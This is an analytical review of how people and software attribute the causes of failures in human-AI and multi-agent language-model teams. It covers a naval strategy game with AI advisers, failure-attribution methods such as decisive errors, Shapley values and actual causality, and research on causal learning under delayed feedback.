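# Interfaces that help people find the causes of failure in human-AI teams

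## Human-AI teams, late outcomes and the aids that might help

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI agents whose joint actions produce a shared result. An agent here is an AI component that takes actions or gives advice within the team. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, stress that the members depend on each other, so one member's mistake easily affects another. Researchers have studied such teams in video games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare, according to a review of 104 studies by Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. Such teams now do ordinary office work too. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAgen*, describe designers and analysts who set up and maintain teams of agents alongside professional developers.

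When a team fails, someone has to decide what to change. This is easy when the failure directly follows a single action, but when it comes after a long sequence of actions by several agents, people often correct something that had little to do with the failure. Researchers and software companies have built interface features to prevent this, but the evidence that they work is uneven.

### Two settings

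In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) built a naval battle game in which a person commands one side with five aircraft and two AI advisers. DefenseAI recommends how many aircraft to send to protect the commander's own carrier, and OffenseAI recommends how many to send against the enemy's. Each adviser receives information only about its own region. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, both recommendations appear in a chat box, and the commander has 30 seconds to type in an allocation while the battle continues. An aircraft stays active for at most two minutes and cannot fly again, so one launched too early is unavailable later. Running scores appear in a corner of the screen, but the final result is a single number shown in a box at the end. The box shows every negative score as zero, so a narrow loss looks the same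 as a heavy one.

The other setting is an office or a software company where someone works with a team of language-model agents. These are programs that use a large language model to plan, write messages and operate tools such as a web browser. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an Orchestrator assigns work to a WebSurfer, a FileSurfer and a Coder. Suppose an analyst asks such a team how much a competitor raised its prices last year. At step 6, the WebSurfer opens a page with figures for the wrong year. At step 15, the Coder correctly computes a percentage from those figures, and at step 40 the Orchestrator returns a tidy report with the wrong number in it. The analyst looks first at the calculation and rewrites the Coder's instructions, but this doesn't fix the WebSurfer's mistake, so the next report is wrong too.

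A run is one attempt at a task from start to outcome, such as one game for the commander or one request and its answer for the analyst. A step is a single action, message or decision within the run, such as the commander's third allocation or the WebSurfer's visit to the page. A trace is the ordered record of a run's steps. In the naval game, a trace would list both recommendations, the commander's allocation and the state of the battle, minute by minute.

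For the analyst's team, the trace comes from logs that the software writes as it works. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, sorts logging methods by whether they capture the whole run, single calls to a model or tool, or messages between agents. Some methods capture more than one of these. Wang, Sun and colleagues also caution that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. For example, if the log records the time and duration of the WebSurfer's visit but omits the text of the page, the analyst cannot discover from it that the year was wrong.

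Both people face delayed feedback, learning the outcome only after a sequence of decisions. They then have to work out how much each of many steps or agents contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, where late rewards create the same problem.

If each of the commander's seven decisions simply added or subtracted a fixed number of points, the final score would give one equation with seven unknowns, and the commander would need at least seven suitably varied games to solve for them. The running score helps somewhat, but the problem is harder than this because the decisions also interact: an aircraft spent in minute two is unavailable in minute five. One practitioner who spoke to Wang and colleagues for the *XAgen* study had the same problem with a loop of three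 language-model agents and could not answer the question "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?"

### Why the cause is hard to find

The length of the logs is the most obvious obstacle to finding the cause of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures of language-model teams and asked three experts to label each with the agent and step at fault. The Magentic-One runs had between 5 and 130 steps. The experts spent 23 to 31 hours each, or almost half an hour of expert time per failure, although about two-thirds of all 184 runs had ten steps or fewer. Where an agent had browsed the web, the experts also had to visit the sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

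The agents also depend on one another. The output of one is often the input of the next, so a step that works correctly can still produce a wrong result if its input is wrong, as the Coder's does in the analyst's case. A developer whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed for *XAgen* pointed out that a later action may also make up for an earlier failure, so a trace can contain glaring errors that did no harm. Another interviewee had seen agents carry on to the end after their output was plainly wrong. In the naval game, the agents draw on a shared supply of aircraft, so every plane sent to attack leaves one fewer for defence.

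An early error may look reasonable at the time and become apparent only many steps later. *MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence of how hard such errors are to notice. The study used a small language model to score each step in failed traces by how unexpected its text was, given everything before it. In the Magentic-One traces short enough for this analysis, the step that experts had marked as the root cause was among the five most surprising only about 27% of the time. The surprising steps tended to be the ones where the damage became visible. People who skim a trace for whatever looks odd may well be misled in the same way, and in ordinary work they have no correct answer to check the intermediate steps against.

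Chance also makes failures hard to diagnose. Language models generate text partly at random, and *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the same agents can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical input. This undermines the most natural test of a diagnosis, which is to change something and try again. If a team succeeds 60% of the time anyway, a useless edit to the Coder's instructions will appear to work 60% of the time. Several repeat runs would expose the coincidence, but they take time. One *XAgen* interviewee sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix.

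### The kinds of aid

The simplest aid is a readable trace, such as a flowchart of the run or a layered summary that a person can expand down to the raw messages, as in Sheng and colleagues' DiLLS tool. In automatic failure attribution, a program names the agent and step that caused a failed run. This brings a risk of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking. An explanation gives a reason for the failure, often as a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different. For the analyst, the counterfactual might be that the percentage would have been right if the WebSurfer had opened the page for the following year.

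Other tools let people ask questions about a failed run or replay it with changes. *AgentGUI* (2026) lists several current systems for watching and steering agents, including AGDebugger, which lets a developer edit a message and reset the team to an earlier point. Feedback on single decisions supplements the final score with a judgement on each choice, so a commander could learn that the second launch came too early even in a game that ended well. In reviews after a run, the team goes back over what happened. Summaries of many runs are meant to reveal patterns that no single run can show. InconLens, for instance, lines up repeated runs of the same task at shared milestones so that a developer can see where the successful and failed ones diverge.

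### Three results that an aid may have

An aid can improve one of three outcomes without improving the others. The first is aided performance, which is how well people diagnose failures while they have the aid. The second is transfer, which is how well they diagnose new failures after the aid is removed. The third is what people do in later runs, such as when the commander launches aircraft or which instructions the analyst rewrites.

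Research on learning has long distinguished aided performance from transfer. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects "with" a technology, which appear while a person is using it, from effects "of" it, which remain when the person works alone. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles*, a paper on teaching people to lift safely at work, applies a similar test to feedback, which counts as promoting learning only if the improvement persists after the feedback stops. The paper also describes a "guidance effect", in which learners come to rely on the feedback instead of the information in the task itself, and get worse when the feedback is removed. A fault-finding program that always highlights the step that caused the failure could plausibly have this effect on someone who never learns to read the trace.

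Recent experiments with AI assistants show that the gap can be real, though most of them concern tasks other than diagnosing a team's failures. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, participants worked through fraction problems with or without an AI assistant in a sidebar, then all solved three more alone. The assisted group did better while it had the assistant, but it solved only 71% of the later problems, against 77% for the group that had never had the assistant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%. This last comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how to use the assistant.

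An experiment with programmers is closer to fault-finding. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help, and found that the help impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on the debugging questions. Reading faulty code differs somewhat from reading the trace of a team of agents, but the skills surely overlap.

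The kind of help people get may matter as much as whether they get any. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a board-game puzzle with an assistant and then tried similar puzzles without it, which the paper calls a test of near-transfer. People tended to play better on the later puzzles if the assistant had explained the current position (a correlation of about 0.23), and worse if it had just supplied the next move (about −0.24). These correlations are modest and may partly reflect differences between the people who ask for each kind of help. It is a conjecture that they carry over to fault-finding, but if they do, people should learn more from an aid that shows the state of a run at each point than from one that only identifies the source of the failure.

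Better behaviour in later runs is also separate from what the analyst learns. An analyst may learn to spot a bad source quickly and still have no means of making the WebSurfer avoid one. The next run can also improve without the analyst learning anything. In a small trial of the XAgen tool by Wang and colleagues, some participants copied text from the automatic judge's comments straight into the agents' instructions. Such a repair may work well, but it is little evidence of whether the person could find the next fault unaided.

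Which result matters most depends on the job. Someone who will always have the tool open, and time to use it, may only need to perform well with its help. The commander has 30 seconds per decision and can hardly consult a diagnosis during a battle, so he or she must remember the lessons from reviewing one game and apply them in the next without the review on screen. In the naval experiment, players often responded to a loss by delaying their attacks in later games, when changing their defence would have helped more.

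### Causing a failure and deserving blame for it

An action caused a run to fail, roughly, if a different action at that step would have changed the outcome. Blame also depends on things such as what the actor could have known and what its role required. Parakh and Feigh deliberately supplied poorly trained advisers in some of their games. A commander who followed bad advice and lost may well have caused the loss, if another allocation would have won, yet few people would mainly blame the commander. Similarly, if the web page in the analyst's case had the wrong year in its heading, the WebSurfer's visit would still be the step that made the report wrong, even though the WebSurfer read the page correctly. The sensible repair would be to have the team check a second source.

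AI agents also complicate blame because they can keep detailed records of how a decision came about but, as Gonzalez and colleagues argue, cannot hold moral agency or bear responsibility for harm. When technical papers speak of the "responsible agent", they usually mean the agent whose step caused the failure. Even this usage mixes cause with blame. The labelling guide that Zhang and colleagues gave their experts asked for the one agent directly responsible for each failure. If several agents had made mistakes, the guide told the experts to choose the most serious mistake, and it allowed for some subjectivity. But the most serious mistake may not have caused the failure, which can result from a minor slip. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

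People who work with AI also assign blame unevenly. Kargarnovin and colleagues note studies in which players were biased in blaming AI teammates for lost games. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier work in which people tended to share credit for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. An interface that marks one agent as the source of a failure may encourage that tendency, even when the mark means only that a change at that agent's step would have prevented the failure.

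## What counts as the cause of a team's failure

Whether it is correct to attribute a failure to a particular step or agent depends on what counts as causing the failure. Researchers have proposed several standards, and applying them to the same run can lead to different attributions even when nobody disputes what happened.

### The decisive error

Most research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues define this formally by imagining that a failed run is repeated with one agent's mistaken action replaced by a correct one. All the earlier steps stay the same, and the run continues from the corrected step to its end. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds. When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

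In the analyst's failed report, the WebSurfer's visit to the wrong page passes this test, and the Coder's correct calculation does not.

The result of this test depends on how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that someone also corrects every later mistake, the test is too easy to pass. Correcting a harmless mistake at step 2 would seem to prevent the failure, because the mistake at step 10 that caused it would be corrected too. *DeFA* (2026), a method in which a language model judges the trace, avoids this problem. The model considers what would happen if the agents continued from the corrected state without further corrections, so they may repeat their later mistakes.

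On this stricter reading, many failures may have no decisive error. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looked for single-step repairs in the failed runs of individual agents working on arithmetic, programming and web research. A language model wrote three alternative versions of each step, and the step counted as responsible if at least one of them turned the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), and in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps counted as responsible. The repair rate was highest for school arithmetic (52.4%), where the cause was typically a single miscalculation. It was lowest for a set of hard web questions (21.9%), where the agent had often failed to find the information it needed.

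These figures are rough. Outside the programming tasks, the method predicted the outcome of each change instead of rerunning the agent. A step could also fail the test just because all three alternatives were poor.

The preference for the earliest step is also open to question. *DCFA* (2026) defends the decisive error as the most actionable point for repair. That is often reasonable, since correcting an early mistake keeps the team from building on it, but a later repair can be easier. The analyst may be unable to make the WebSurfer choose better pages, yet could easily tell the Coder to check the year before calculating. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* compares how directly each explains the failure. In one of its examples, an error at step 12 leads to one at step 16 and then to one at step 19, and the method selects step 16.

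*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) picks the last step at which a fresh attempt still changes the odds of failure by more than chance would explain. Rerunning a team of language models from an early step also reruns every later step, and those steps can turn out differently by chance, so even an irrelevant first step can seem to have caused the failure. If a run contains two mistakes and correcting either one would have prevented the failure, Shah's rule picks the second mistake, although the decisive error is the first.

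### Dividing a failure among several agents

Neither rule measures how much each adviser contributed to a loss. A common measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide gains or costs among people who act together. The agents are corrected one at a time, in every possible order, and an agent's Shapley value is the average improvement in the result from correcting that agent.

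Suppose DefenseAI gave bad advice in minute two of a naval game and OffenseAI gave bad advice in minute five. The commander followed both and scored 0. Correcting only the defence advice would have raised the score to 6, correcting only the offence advice would have raised it to 2, and correcting both would have raised it to 10. If the defence advice is corrected first, that adds 6 points and the offence correction adds the other 4. If the offence advice is corrected first, that adds 2 points and the defence correction adds the other 8. Each AI's share of the loss is the average of what its correction adds in the two orders, so DefenseAI's share is 7 (the average of 6 and 8) and OffenseAI's is 3 (the average of 4 and 2).

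For n agents, let v(S) be the score when the agents in group S are corrected. Agent i's share is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what correcting i adds at that point.

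*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives the main argument for this formula. No other method meets all of these conditions: the shares always add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on how much correcting that agent would add, never falling when that amount rises. The paper compares the formula with a simpler measure, the gain from correcting one agent while leaving the others unchanged. In the naval game, this measure gives 6 and 2, leaving two of the ten lost points unassigned.

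The standards diverge further if the numbers change. In the table below, a score of 5 or more counts as a win.

| Case | Defence corrected | Offence corrected | Both corrected | Decisive error | Gain from each correction alone | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 | 2 | 10 | Defence advice | 6 and 2 | 7 and 3 |
| Either correction suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | Defence advice | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
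| The team needs both | 0 | 0 | 10 | None | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

When either correction suffices, the defence advice is the decisive error only because it came first. If OffenseAI had erred in minute two and DefenseAI in minute five, the offence advice would be the decisive error. When the team needs both corrections to win, there is no decisive error, because neither correction alone would prevent the loss. The result also depends on the threshold for winning. If the team had needed 8 points to win the original game, neither correction alone would have been enough, and that game would have no decisive error either.

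The Shapley value gives a sensible division in all three cases, but it gives the same division in the last two. A share of 5 therefore doesn't show whether correcting that adviser alone would have been enough or would have achieved nothing. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four agents, where they varied how many agents had to change their behaviour for the team to do better. When one was enough, the blame under the one-at-a-time measure added up to more than the loss. When two had to change, every agent's blame under that measure was zero. The total of the Shapley shares stayed the same throughout.

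Shapley shares are also flawed as a way of holding agents to account, because an agent can sometimes receive more blame for performing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues showed this with an agent that could override its partner's moves for a penalty. The agent performed best when it had an accurate picture of its partner, but its Shapley blame was not lowest then. They also proved that any method that avoids this flaw must give up another property, such as having the shares add up to the whole loss. The flaw matters more to a manager who rewards people according to their scores than to an analyst looking for something to repair. Their measures also apply to average performance under fixed strategies, whereas a person diagnosing a failure usually wants to know about one run.

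The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Seven decisions give 128 combinations to score, and a trace of 130 steps gives far too many to try. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) nevertheless applies Shapley values to teams of language models, and Shah makes the computation manageable by sampling orders at random. In a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. The three estimates summed to 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91. The method can therefore recover a known answer in a very small example, but this is little evidence that it works on long traces of real work.

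### Actual causality

Philosophers and computer scientists use "actual causality" for the question of what caused a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes events of that kind. The traditional legal test is whether the event would have happened without the action. The test for a decisive error is a version of this test, with a rule for choosing among steps when more than one passes.

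*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the weakness of the but-for test with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's aim was just as good and his rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it. A team can fail in the same way. If one air raid sinks the carrier while a second, equally deadly raid is on its way, better defence against the first would not have saved the ship.

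Halpern's definition, which revises earlier ones that he developed with Judea Pearl, has three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts such that, if these stay as they actually were and the suspected cause changes, the outcome no longer happens. The set may be empty.
3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the second condition.

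In the story of the rocks, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because there is no fact we could hold fixed that would make the bottle's survival depend on whether he throws.

The definition also separates the two cases in which the Shapley shares are equal. If correcting either piece of bad advice alone would have won the naval game, each piece is a cause by itself. If the team needed both corrections to win, the cause is the pair, and each piece is only part of it. Halpern makes the same distinction between a forest fire that required both lightning and an arsonist's match and one that either could have started alone.

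In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use an earlier version of the definition to measure an action's degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the naval game, each adviser's responsibility is 1 when either correction suffices and 1/2 when the team needs both. These values are more useful for planning a repair than two equal shares, because a value below 1 means that changing that action alone will not be enough.

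Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected to have, given what it knew. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

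All of these verdicts depend on a model of how the events influence one another. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. In the bottle example, Suzy and Billy have the same role in a model that includes only their two throws, and distinguishing them requires another variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern knows of no proof that settles which definition is right, and argues only that the revised version is useful.

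### Agents that react to one another

Holding facts in place is questionable when those facts are the decisions of agents who react to what others do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and poisons the other one. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. By Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin's choice were held in place. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

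Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a condition: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. They also require that the cause and the facts held in place together contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes the bodyguard's choice. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for violations of these two requirements changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the formula. The naval game has the same structure. If DefenseAI had given better advice in minute two, the commander would have seen a different battle in minute three and might well have sent different aircraft.

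A correction may work largely through such reactions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis together. In one failed treatment, the estimated chance of success was 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46% of this effect came from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. A correction that works through teammates' reactions seems more fragile, because it helps only if they react as predicted.

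The methods in both studies need a causal model of how every agent would respond and what part chance played in the run. When chance is involved, several models can fit all the observations but differ on what would have happened otherwise, so the researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them. A simulator can supply such a model, but an analyst studying a team of language models has no equivalent and can at best rerun the team many times and see how often a change helps.

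### What this asks of an interface

If a trace viewer marks one decisive error in red, it hides any other correction that would have worked equally well, even though that correction may be easier to make. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found real failures that several different interventions could each repair. A single mark does more harm when the team needs two corrections, because the commander improves only the defence, scores 0 again, and may conclude that the defence was never the problem.

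A single mark also hides reasonable disagreement. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. Some of this may reflect how strict each expert was, and the experts were free to mark several steps instead of one decisive error. But people can also disagree about what the team should have done. One analyst may expect it to search the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code. Zhang and colleagues' experts, by contrast, discussed their uncertain cases until they agreed on one label, so the final labels do not show where another answer was defensible.

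In and colleagues propose ranking the suspect steps by how many experts marked them. This is an improvement when correcting any one of the steps would be enough. It doesn't help when two steps need correcting together, because someone who works down the list one item at a time will see every repair fail. A better display would list possible repairs instead of suspect steps, and would group changes that work only in combination. It would also show whether someone had rerun the team with each repair or a model had only predicted that the repair would work. The commander would read "correct the defence or the offence" after one game and "correct the defence and the offence" after another. A chart of Shapley shares would show the same two equal bars for both games.

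## How people misjudge causes when outcomes come late

A commander without such a display has to use the battle and the final score to work out which decisions to change. Parakh and Feigh studied how people do this when two AI agents advise them, and concluded that players often changed the wrong decisions after a loss. Older experiments on causal learning make this plausible, but their naval experiment is weaker evidence for it than the paper suggests.

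### The naval experiment

Thirty people played the game in person. Parakh and Feigh excluded three who had played a version with six identical games and one who had used the interface incorrectly. The remaining 26 were all video game players aged 18 to 39. Each played two practice games, then six test games, and earned $15 to $25 depending on performance. Parakh and Feigh had trained both advisers by reinforcement learning, without a human in the loop. Players got advice from the fully trained versions in the medium and hard games and from the poorly trained ones in the easy games.

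Parakh and Feigh sorted the games by whether the player used the five aircraft mostly to attack, mostly to defend, or about equally for both. For the balanced games, they also recorded whether the player attacked early or late, whether the player began defending as soon as enemy aircraft arrived or later, and whether the player launched several defenders at once or gradually. A separate category covered erratic games, in which the player sent defenders when no enemy was present.

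The best scores came from a balanced split with a late, gradual defence. This fits the two-minute limit on each aircraft, since aircraft launched together are all gone soon afterwards. DefenseAI recommended defending immediately with several aircraft at once, so players had to override it to do well. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score.

Parakh and Feigh found that players changed strategy more after a bad game, one that ended with a displayed score of zero, than after a good one. The size of this difference depended on their previous strategy (χ² = 11.85, p = .008). Players who had mostly attacked, or had defended immediately with several aircraft, changed strategy most often, while those who had mostly defended tended to carry on. Players also moved further towards defence after very bad games, with a true score of −4 or lower, than after very good ones (p = .043). They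 found no reliable difference with a threshold of one point either way.

Few of these changes led to the late, gradual defence that scored best. Many players instead kept the same defence and attacked later. Parakh and Feigh report a test of this pattern (χ² = 9.18, p = .002) and a similar test that includes players who changed the timing of their defence (χ² = 8.01, p = .005). They interpret the pattern as "biased error attribution", in which players corrected the attack although the defence had caused the poor scores.

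### Did the players misjudge the cause?

Parakh and Feigh infer what players believed from what the players did. After every game, players answered a questionnaire about whether each adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion and what they themselves would do differently next time. The answers might show directly whom the players blamed, but Parakh and Feigh have not analysed them.

Without those answers, the behaviour has at least two explanations. A player who delays the attack may believe that OffenseAI gave bad advice, or may believe that the defence was too thin and hold back aircraft to strengthen it later. Parakh and Feigh consider the second explanation plausible. If so, the player has correctly identified the defence as the problem but chosen a poor way to fix it.

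What counts as a correct response is also uncertain. Late, gradual defence scored best across the games that people played, but nobody has proved that it is the best strategy, and it may not have been the best response in every game. Parakh and Feigh also compared players' choices with a sequence of recommendations from games that the AI played without a human. Once a player departed from that sequence, the battle and the advice changed, so Parakh and Feigh judged some players on decisions that those players never faced.

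The changing difficulty of the games is a more serious problem. Sixteen players had the games in the order medium, easy, hard, medium, easy, hard, and ten had medium, hard, easy, medium, easy, hard. Scores tended to be negative in the hard games and positive in the easy ones. Every hard game except the last was followed by an easier one, so a bad result often came just before a weaker enemy. Players could see the enemy's aircraft and their health, so a player who waited longer to attack in the next game may have been responding to that battle instead of the previous loss. Advice quality also changed with difficulty, since only the easy games had poorly trained advisers.

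The test for the timing of the attack may not even measure changes in timing. The published coefficients and standard errors correspond to the following totals, for pairs of consecutive games in which the player kept the same defence:

| Attack in the earlier game | Earlier game was bad | Earlier game was good |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

A test of association on these four numbers gives exactly the published χ² of 9.18. Each of the model's fitted averages is half the corresponding total, as expected if the totals combined players who changed their timing with players who kept it. If so, the test shows that early attackers had more bad games than late attackers, and does not measure who changed their timing afterwards. The paper's charts do show frequent shifts from early to late attack after bad games, but the p-value of .002 would not be evidence for those shifts.

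These totals also make the players' correction look more reasonable. Players who attacked early had a bad result in 11 of 15 games, while those who attacked late had one in 2 of 12. Difficulty may explain some or all of this difference, but a player who noticed the pattern would have had some reason to attack later.

The experiment did not test any aid for finding causes. The interface varied only in whether it showed a confidence score beside each recommendation. Half the players saw the score, and the analysis pools the two groups. Parakh and Feigh suggest that interfaces should show how much each decision contributed to the result, but they tested neither this nor prompts that ask players to reflect on a loss. A better test of misattribution would randomise the difficulty, ask players which decision they would change, and rerun the game from that decision to see whether the change helped.

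### How delay weakens causal learning

Simpler experiments give better evidence that delay hides causes, because the experimenter controls what causes what. In the 1980s, David Shanks and colleagues asked people to judge how strongly pressing a key made a triangle light up. The key worked 75% of the time, but people no longer detected the connection when the triangle lit up more than two seconds after the press. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, argued that this may happen because people expect a computer to respond at once, rather than because of a general limit on human reasoning. Their experiments showed that how much a delay harms people's judgments depends on how long a delay they expect.

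In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May (2009) investigated what people credit with an effect when they overlook its true cause. Participants watched a film of a tank driving across a training range and rolling over disks on the ground. Some disks set off an explosion, either immediately or after two or five seconds. The instructions warned that aircraft too high to see might also bomb the tank, though every explosion came from a disk. After each film, participants rated how strongly the disks caused explosions, and how likely explosions were with and without a disk.

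A simple measure of causal strength is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(explosion | disk) − P(explosion | no disk).

If half the disks set off an explosion and nothing else does, ΔP is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Suppose the explosions come five seconds late and a viewer attributes all of them to the aircraft. To that viewer, explosions never follow disks but do happen without them, so ΔP appears negative and the disks seem to protect the tank.

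The 23 participants in the first experiment made a milder version of this mistake. As the delay grew, they judged explosions less likely with a disk and more likely without one, and they gave the disks lower ratings for causal strength. When the instructions had described the disks as possible landmines, which should explode immediately, the average rating in three of the delayed conditions was slightly negative. Buehner and May admit that one question was ambiguous, because someone who knew that the disk had triggered a late explosion could still truthfully answer that the tank was no longer on the disk when it exploded. The ratings of causal strength, which also fell, do not have this ambiguity.

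Knowing that the explosions might be delayed helped some people. Another group read that the disks might be sensors that launched a missile from several miles away. Those who then saw a five-second delay in their first film gave the disks nearly correct ratings throughout the experiment. Those who first saw immediate explosions lost the benefit of the instructions, perhaps because one vivid example convinced them that all the effects should be quick.

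In a second experiment, some participants first watched the tank drive for a minute with no disks and no explosions, which gave them evidence that the aircraft were not dropping bombs. They then rated the delayed disks as highly as the immediate ones if they saw delayed explosions first, but the benefit again disappeared if they saw immediate explosions first. A comparable aid for the commander would be a game with no enemy action in some region, so that the effects of the commander's own launches are easier to see.

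More practice did not have the same benefit. In the third experiment, 24 people saw 16, 24 or 32 disks before giving a rating. The average rating was 60 out of 100 for immediate explosions and 31 for explosions after five seconds, and the longer films did not improve the ratings of delayed causes. In one group of six, the average fell from 61 after 16 disks to 15 after 32, probably because that group always saw the short delayed film first, before any immediate explosions. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from practice.

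*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review of feedback in learning, describes evidence that cues to how events divide into trials improve causal judgments despite a delay. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, an added signal raised people's ratings of an action when its outcome came six seconds later, but not when it came two seconds later. An interface that marked when a decision began to affect the battle might help in a similar way, though these experiments did not involve managing a team.

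These experiments differ considerably from the naval game. The commander knows that the final score comes at the end and would not expect a launch to change the result within two seconds. But commanders probably also look for causes at the delay they expect. A commander who expects bad defence to cause immediate damage may not connect a carrier lost in minute six with aircraft wasted in minute two, and may conclude instead that the enemy was too strong.

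### How the order of events guides people

People also infer causes from the order of events. This is mostly sensible, because an effect cannot come before its cause, but it can mislead them when events appear in an order that does not match how one influenced another.

In *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by David Lagnado and Steven Sloman. Participants watched a computer virus spread through a network several times and had to infer which computers were connected. Computers displayed their infections at different times, and the order sometimes conflicted with the evidence about which computers tended to be infected together. Participants preferred networks that fitted the order. According to *The order of things* (2014), people rely on order even when it conflicts with the results of interventions, in which someone changes one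 part of a system and observes what happens to the rest.

Bramley and colleagues explain why a single sequence can be persuasive. They compare people with a model that starts with a probability for each possible causal structure S and updates it after observing the data d:

P(S | d) ∝ P(d | S) × P(S).

In the simplest version, only the order of events matters. If a causal structure allows N different orders, each has probability 1/N, and any other order has probability zero. A structure that allows few orders therefore gets more support when one of them occurs.

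In the analyst's team, the WebSurfer opens a page, the Coder makes a calculation, and the Orchestrator writes a sentence in the report. In a chain, the page affects the calculation and the calculation affects the sentence, so only one order is possible. In a fork, the page affects the calculation and the sentence separately, so three orders are possible, with the calculation coming before the sentence, after it or at the same time. If the analyst sees the page, then the calculation, then the sentence, the odds of a chain over a fork triple. After three runs with the same order, the odds are 27 times their starting value.

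A repeated order of steps is evidence that later steps depend on earlier ones only if the order could have varied. A team of language-model agents may work in the same order every time because the Orchestrator schedules it that way. If a calculation always comes before a sentence for this reason, the order is no evidence that the sentence depends on the calculation, even though the trace makes them look like a chain. An analyst might then spend an hour correcting a calculation that the Orchestrator never used.

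Timing can also help people identify causes. In four experiments, Bramley and colleagues found that people's judgments fitted a model that ruled out causal structures made impossible by the order of events and favoured those in which the delays between causes and effects were similar each time. Even when events always came in the same order, people could tell a chain from a fork by how much the intervals varied. The participants watched short clips of simple three-component devices, where delays reflected how the device worked, but delays in an agent's trace may reflect a slow website or a busy server.

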